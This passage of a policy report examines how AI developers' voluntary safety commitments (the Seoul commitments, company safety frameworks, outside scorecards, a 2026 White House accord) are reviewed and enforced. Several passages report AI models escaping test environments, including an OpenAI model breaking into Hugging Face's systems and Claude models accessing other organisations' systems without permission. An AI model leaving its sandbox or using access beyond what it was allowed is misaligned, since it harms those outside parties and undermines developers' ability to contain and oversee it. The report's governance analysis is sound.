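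Governments address this unevenness mainly through peer review. Officials from other countries' NCPs visit an office, interview the people who deal with it and publish recommendations, and the office reports back about a year later. The eight NCPs that reported back in 2025 had carried out 36 of their 68 recommendations fully, 25 partly and seven not at all. This is a decent record, but the offices struggled with recommendations to restructure or hire more staff, which probably matter most to complainants. Reviews were voluntary until recently, and the first mandatory ones began in 2025.

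Like the Basel reviews, these are checks on governments. OECD Watch, an adhering government, or the OECD's business and trade union advisory bodies can also ask the OECD's Investment Committee whether an NCP handled a case properly. The Committee may recommend improvements, but the Decision forbids it from reaching conclusions about individual companies. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, an analysis from a civil society perspective, argues that the update raised expectations of companies but required few specific improvements from NCPs.

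### From mines to AI models

The 2023 update also extended the Guidelines' expectations on technology, so companies should now carry out due diligence on science, technology and innovation. They should look for actual and potential harms, deal with them and report on what they did. The OECD then wrote guidance on how to do this for AI and released it at the 2026 AI summit in India, according to the Australian National Contact Point's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses* notes that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance.

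The guidance is voluntary and covers suppliers of data, computing power and finance as well as companies that develop or use AI. Some of its advice resembles what the Seoul signers promised. The OECD suggests that companies set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate, and tells them to stop activities that cause harm. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one instead. The guidance refers readers to related provisions in many other AI frameworks, but not to the Seoul commitments.

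The OECD expects the guidance to help NCPs decide on alleged violations, so a complainant could use it to argue that a developer had fallen short. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* recommends this use, although the group is disappointed that the text does not spell out the many harms AI can cause.

So far NCPs have little experience with AI companies. Thirteen of the new complaints in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI, but the OECD's annual report mentions no case against a frontier developer. A complaint about the climate effects of OpenAI's activities went to independent UN human rights experts instead, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*. The Uber case is probably the closest precedent, since it partly concerned the risks of letting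 algorithms decide which drivers to cut off.

### A complaint under the Seoul commitments

Suppose a research group believes that a company broke its Seoul promise by releasing a model whose risks exceed the company's own threshold. An NCP could probably accept a complaint that the company had failed to carry out due diligence under the Guidelines, and treat the promise as evidence of what the company considered necessary. An NCP or a new body would need a mandate from governments to hear a complaint about the promise itself.

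An office handling complaints about AI commitments would also need evidence that outsiders do not have, such as unpublished test results and records of internal decisions. Signers would have to agree in advance to provide it. The average NCP has fewer than two full-time staff, so the office would need its own specialists or help from a government AI institute. It would also have to keep dangerous technical details secret. NCPs already restrict what the parties may disclose, but stricter secrecy would leave the public more dependent on the final statement.

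A procedure that takes 29 months would be too slow, because the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. The office would need to give a provisional opinion within weeks, ideally before release. The company's own staff would often be best placed to complain early. NCPs should try to protect complainants from reprisals, but only within their capacities, so employees would need stronger legal protection.

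Several signers are headquartered in the US, and the NCP of the headquarters country usually takes the lead. The US office has traditionally declined to say whether companies breached the Guidelines, so a Seoul office would need an explicit duty to reach a verdict. Zhipu AI in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are based in countries that do not adhere to the Guidelines. The NCP of an adhering country could still hear a complaint about them if they operated there. The French NCP heard such a complaint about the fashion retailer Shein and found in September 2025 that it had not followed several of the Guidelines' provisions. Shein disputed the findings.

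Governments could add a penalty, for example by refusing contracts or export support to signers that broke their promises or would not cooperate. But a company that expected this might withdraw its signature, or never sign. To prevent that, governments would have to apply the procedure to every frontier developer, as they already do for multinationals under the Guidelines.

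## The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Anyone complaining that a company had broken the commitments would have to start from the text, which leaves many decisions to the companies.

### Eight commitments

The text groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Companies should manage risks effectively (I to V), be accountable for developing models safely (VI), and be open with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII). The copy in AGORA shows how much room each commitment leaves:

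| | What the company promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks, including before deployment | Whether to assess them during training and consider outside tests ("as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within them | Which safeguards to use |
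| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model | Whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To adhere to I to V and assign staff and resources | Who, if anyone, outside the company it answers to |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out I to VI | What to withhold as risky or commercially sensitive |
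| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its conduct | Whether they take part at all |

Most of the other commitments depend on the thresholds. A company should explain how it chose them and give examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need their approval. The thresholds should also be consistent with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined.

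Suppose a company decides that none of its models should be able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can. Under commitment IV, the company may still release the model if it adds filters and judges that they bring the risk below the threshold. If no safeguard would do that, it must not deploy the model or develop it further. But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the filters, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from the company or one of its employees.

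The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A signer whose models have fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to assess, although the promise to publish a safety framework has no explicit exception for such companies.

### Companies and states

Nine of the 16 original signers were American. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the US, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government added new names to its official page on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit opened in Paris.

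China's government took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement, according to the UK government's summary. Those countries and the EU aimed to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready to discuss in Paris. Shared thresholds would have given the companies a common reference point for commitment II, but the companies' frameworks still used different thresholds in December 2025.

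Neither host assigned any organisation to follow up. In July 2025 a member of the UK parliament asked what the government was doing to make signers honour their promises. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected signers "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Clark added that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had ongoing discussions with major developers. The Seoul text does not oblige companies to answer any questions the Institute asks in these discussions.

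### What the companies published

The signers had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. About a week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 original signers had not done everything they promised. It named Mistral, but also Meta and xAI, which had published documents that the group considered insufficient. xAI's first framework, for example, was only a draft.

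Twelve of the 20 signers eventually published a framework. METR's comparison from December 2025 records whether each one contains conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and for halting its development. Combined with METR's list of the companies that had published nothing or something else, it gives this picture:

| What the signer had published | Signers |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
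| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks across its frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

All 20 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but only six had written a framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment. That count is generous because it includes any such condition, strict or not.

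The record had improved little by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published frameworks by then, almost 16 months after the deadline. The index describes Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. At least for Anthropic, this description relies on the company's own survey answers.

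Mistral objected to the index's approach, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that its customers can adapt its openly available models and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that a handful of companies should not decide privately what is safe for everyone else. These arguments could justify a different kind of framework, but they do not explain why Mistral has published none. Meta, which was also releasing open models when it signed, did publish a framework.

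### Sixteen companies, sixteen standards

A model could be too dangerous to release under one company's framework and acceptable under another's. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic set a threshold that a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a biological weapon. OpenAI also considered help for novices, but measured it against what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and does not focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

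Unlike the Basel standards, the Seoul commitments set no common minimum, so a reviewer can ask whether a company followed its own framework but has no agreed way to decide whether that framework was strict enough.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to stop

Companies can also change their frameworks after signing. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

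The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In October 2024, five months after signing the Seoul commitments, Anthropic widened this exception. The company could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

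In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. That promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can contain the risks of such models and Anthropic has not yet matched those competitors.

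Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and started publishing regular risk reports. Their conclusion is reasonable as a judgement of the policy as a whole. In reaching it, they also concede that the promise to stop, which the UK government had put near the top of its Seoul announcement, was probably never very reliable.

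Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on how one reads the clause on changes. Signers may change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. Commitment IV, which contains the promise to stop, is one of those paragraphs. On a generous reading, a signer may therefore withdraw even that promise, while on a stricter reading it may change how it keeps the promise but must still keep it. The stricter reading seems more natural because the clause concerns approaches to meeting the three outcomes, but nobody has the authority to decide between them.

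At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to anything. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, the fourth revision since the February rewrite.

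### OpenAI's rule meets a real case

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new version, it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the critical level in an area such as cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

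OpenAI had to consider applying this rule in August 2026. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra had also stopped, but some training and testing continued under stricter security.

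This was a real slowdown, and OpenAI reported that the security work had caused great cost and delay. It is less clear whether the company followed its own rule, which applies when a model reaches the critical level, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI decided how to classify the model, which work to stop and when to resume it. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, whereas a bank that might be below its capital minimum cannot change that minimum. OpenAI's new rules may well be stricter.

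The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted. Readers can confirm the change for Anthropic, at least, by comparing its old and new policies.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to all its free users, without publishing a report on its safety tests. In early April a Google product manager said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already tested the model. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it, Google's spokesperson did not answer.

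Google published a first safety document 22 days after the release. According to TIME, it was eight pages long, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detail, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments in an open letter that PauseAI UK (2025) published. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The parliamentarians asked Google to say when it would publish safety reports for future models, and to stop treating publicly available models as not yet deployed.

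Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. It told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. But Google had given the Institute access only after the public release.

Google's delay in publishing was embarrassing, but it is probably the weaker part of the case against the company. Signers promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, but the text sets no deadline for each model. Commitment I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google said it had done one. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

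PauseAI has a stronger argument under commitment VIII, which requires signers to explain how outsiders help assess their models. Google did not say whether governments had taken part, even when reporters asked directly, and it first named its testers five months after the release. Google could still have argued that commitment VIII requires a general explanation of its practice rather than one for each model. It seems to have fallen short of the commitment's purpose, whether or not it broke the wording.

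Giving the Institute late access is a more serious problem for safety, because tests done after a release cannot prevent it. But it probably did not break the Seoul commitments, because companies need to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". The text also refers specifically to a company's home government, which it defines by the location of the headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is based in California, so the UK was arguably not the relevant home government even though it had co-hosted the summit.

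Developers had already been slow to give governments access to their models before the Seoul summit. At the first AI summit, in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Only Google, therefore, had to decide whether it had complied. The UK government could have given its opinion, and was asked to in a parliamentary question in July 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) shows that Clark repeated that the government expected signers to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a framework Google had recently published, but did not say whether Google had complied. Publicity achieved a little more, since Google named its testers when TIME was preparing to report on the letter.

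Other companies besides Google were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool in early 2025, and xAI had published none for its Grok 4 model by the end of August, according to TIME. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a parliamentary committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

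### The case for the commitments

One advantage of the commitments was speed, since a standard for regulators would probably have taken longer. The hosts secured the signatures six months after the first AI summit, and the companies had less than nine months to publish their frameworks. US regulators, by contrast, are still working on a Basel text from 2017. With so few AI regulators in place in 2024, there may also have been no realistic alternative to a company promise.

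The commitments also reached companies in countries that would probably not have agreed on a common law. Zhipu signed the same text as its American rivals, although China's government did not sign the ministerial statement. Yet METR's list of published frameworks includes none from the three Chinese signers, and two other major Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not signed by mid-2026. The Seoul commitments may have had some indirect influence, since a separate set of Chinese safety commitments mirrors them, according to an analysis that METR links to.

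The strongest evidence in the commitments' favour is the spread of safety frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three companies' policies, and the latest covers twelve. Some companies would probably have published a framework without the commitments, and new laws later gave them another reason to. But most of the frameworks have similar parts, including thresholds, tests and safeguards, which makes them easier to compare and gave lawmakers a starting point.

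Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's announcement that the commitments would "help the public to judge" whether companies were doing enough. They helped in the Gemini dispute because the parliamentarians could point to a numbered promise and ask Google to explain how it had kept it, rather than only call its conduct careless.

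## Who checks whether AI companies keep their promises

Neither the Seoul text nor an earlier set of promises to the White House gave anyone the job of checking on the companies. Academics, campaign groups and research nonprofits took it on. They work mostly from what the companies publish, so they usually know more about a company's documents than about its actions.

### A score for the White House commitments

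In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

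*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

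A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This treats the companies equally, since each controls its own evidence, but a newspaper's proof that a company had broken a promise would not have lowered its score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

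The companies' average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

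The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of them scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, because Palantir has zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores. This discrepancy changes the overall average by less than a point. The companies did just as poorly on some single indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

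A low score on security is hard to interpret because a company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves, and some signers hardly develop models at all. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking, which marks sound and images as AI-generated, was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that don't make models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9 percent.

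The researchers' main caveat is that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the others in private and still scored zero. They also concede that yes-or-no scoring loses detail, that their search was not exhaustive, and that some of the wording is too vague to judge with confidence. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. The 53 percent is therefore best read as the share of indicators for which companies had published adequate evidence, and actual compliance could be higher or lower.

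### Trackers and indices

In February 2025, The Midas Project published a tracker that gave letter grades to the 16 original signers of the Seoul commitments. The group considered the quality of each company's policy and, where it had evidence, whether the company had carried it out. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Ten companies fell short on at least one part of the promise. The other six did everything they promised, so a company could evidently keep its Seoul promise and still get a mediocre grade. The group found all the companies' risk thresholds vague.

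METR's comparison looks for nine elements in each of the twelve published safety frameworks and quotes the relevant passages, but does not grade the companies. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of oversight, and eleven cover the security of model weights. But METR found capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model would pose a severe risk, in only nine. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none, although thresholds are central to the Seoul text. This does not prove a breach, because a company could define its thresholds in some other way.

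METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, which gives it unusual expertise but perhaps also an interest in the idea's success. It says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its contents.

The most detailed scores for the frameworks come from the research nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere 8 percent, and the median across all twelve was 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

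Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could score 54 percent by adopting, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks. Companies could therefore close much of the gap without waiting for better science. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a routine function in banks. SaferAI is not completely independent either. The paper discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

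Comparing documents over time can also reveal that a company has changed its own limits. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, which xAI published in August 2025, omitted those thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, harm from current products, and governance. The institute collects the evidence and sends each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades:

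| Company | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may be more careful than the others, but they also gave the experts more to give them credit for, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. No company had promised to answer the survey or endorse the call, so the index is better as a broad judgement of safety practices than as a check on whether companies have kept their promises.

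### Reporting through the OECD

The G7's code of conduct for AI developers is part of the Hiroshima Process. Companies that report on how they follow the code answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. In September 2025 the OECD brought the answers together in a report that, according to the Future of Life Institute, gave one of the first comparisons of companies' governance and risk management.

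Common questions make the companies easier to compare, and published answers give critics specific claims to test. But a company is unlikely to volunteer what it has failed to do, and it may judge its own conduct generously. For example, Meta claimed to have kept its White House commitment to share information about risks by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers who studied the commitments gave Meta credit for public reporting, but they didn't count information as shared unless it went beyond public disclosure.

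The Hiroshima Process has no equivalent of the foreign officials who check Basel members' rules against the standard. The Future of Life Institute's index uses the scheme as an indicator, but it tracks whether a company has submitted a report, so even an evasive report could count.

### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose two companies promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. One spends six weeks on the tests and publishes a paragraph about them, while the other spends an afternoon and publishes ten pages. A reviewer with only the documents would probably score the second company higher.

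Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong practices and sparse documents, or overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. They say outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. They check whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. The Future of Life Institute likewise has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

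Employees could fill in some of these gaps if they felt free to talk. The institute therefore grades companies on how they treat whistleblowers. It considers Meta's written policy reasonable but says Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise a company.

Companies sometimes let outside reviewers in. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. METR had an opportunity that reviewers working from public documents lack, but it depended on OpenAI's invitation, whereas a bank supervisor should not need the bank's invitation to investigate.

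In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

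OpenAI said that the dismissals of the three safety team members "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News reported that the company did not publicly explain what they had shared or with whom. OpenAI responded both in public and in an internal memo to staff, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

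Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI could have had a good reason to act, since inviting an investigator does not entitle every employee to share whatever they like, and details of a cyberattack can help other attackers. But the dispute may still make outside reviews harder, because employees who deal with METR now know that a former colleague says he was dismissed over how he dealt with it. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

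### How this compares with review in banking

Banking has both jurisdiction-level review, by the Basel Committee, and firm-level review, by national supervisors. The outside reviews of AI companies are all at the level of the firm:

| Reviewer or scheme | What it compares | Evidence | Scale | Right of reply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | A country's rules with the Basel text | Published rules, and data on a sample of banks | Four grades | Country sees the draft, may amend its rules and publishes a reply | Public grade, no penalty |
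| National bank supervisor | A bank's finances and conduct with national rules | The bank's records and staff | Legal minimums, plus the supervisor's judgement | Depends on national law | Restrictions, fines or loss of licence |
| Study of the White House commitments | 16 companies' actions with their own promises | Company publications | 0 to 100 percent | No formal right | Publicity |
| The Midas Project | 16 companies' policies with the Seoul text | Mostly published policies | Letter grades | No formal right | Publicity |
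| METR | 12 frameworks with nine common elements | Published frameworks | No grades | No formal right | Publicity |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks with 65 criteria | Published frameworks | 0 to 100 percent | No formal right, but new scores for frameworks updated during the study | Publicity |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' practices with 37 indicators | Public sources and a voluntary survey | Letter grades | Company can supply evidence through the survey | Publicity |
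| OECD reporting on the G7 code | Nothing: each company describes how it follows the code | The company's own answers | No grades | Company writes the report itself | Publicity |

The best argument for firm-level scores is that companies under the same rules can behave very differently, as 32 banks did when the Basel Committee asked them to assess the same hypothetical loans. A single grade for the United States would not have distinguished Anthropic, which came first in the July 2026 index, from xAI, which came seventh. Firm-level reviewers also do not have to wait for a country to pass a law. The Midas Project announced its results nine days after the deadline for the Seoul frameworks.

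However, most of the AI reviews examine conduct much less closely than a bank supervisor does. The reviews by METR and by Stelling and colleagues compare documents with a list of provisions, which is closer to what Basel assessors do with a country's laws. The nearest equivalent to the exercise with 32 banks is the part of the Future of Life Institute's index that uses public benchmarks to compare different companies' models on the same safety tests. The tests show how a model behaves, but not whether the company assessed its risks before release or would have held it back if the results had been bad.

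The reviewers also have no agreed standard. OpenAI scored 83 percent on the White House commitments and 33 percent for its safety framework, and got a C in the index. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21 percent and Google DeepMind's 20, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The reviewers measured different things, so these results do not contradict one another, but a company can quote its most flattering score while its critics quote the worst. Basel assessors, by contrast, measure every country against a text that the Committee's members approved. The study of the White House commitments came closest to this by scoring companies against their own promises, but its two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores.

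None of these reviewers has authority over the companies. The EU had agreed to let the Basel Committee review its rules, and it had to prove that its deviations did not matter. The study of the White House commitments also put the burden of proof on companies, giving them no points where it found no evidence, but the companies had never agreed to supply any. Four of the nine companies in the index did not answer its survey. Yet even with the EU's agreement, the Basel assessors did not have much power either, since the EU kept its exemption for derivatives after getting a failing grade.

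Publicity may still have some effect. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth to fourth in the index. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached, so the scores were probably not their only reason for doing so.

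## The White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call

Outside reviewers of the Seoul commitments mostly had to rely on documents the companies chose to publish. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to give an auditor access when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did the president of OpenAI. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

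The accord came after several AI models had escaped their test environments. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

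### Four layers

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Most of its wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
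2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to another firm's server. The controls should raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should discover that the alarm is faulty, and if the team misses it, the auditor should find it. The board committee then reads the auditor's report and makes the managers repair the alarm. If the committee does nothing, there is no fifth layer to order the repair, whereas in banking a supervisor could read a similar report and do so.

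The accord is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul text, which left them optional. But its four layers include no risk thresholds and no promise to halt a dangerous model. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used them for harm. Those agencies can pursue crimes, but a company's failure to hire an auditor is not one. Duball notes that Trump did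 not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that could treat a broken public promise as deception.

The signers also accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. This does not commit them to supporting a law, and people at the White House that day already disagree about what comes next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as complete. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start.

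### The task force and its deadlines

Unlike the hosts at Seoul, who gave nobody the job of following up, the White House gave it to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

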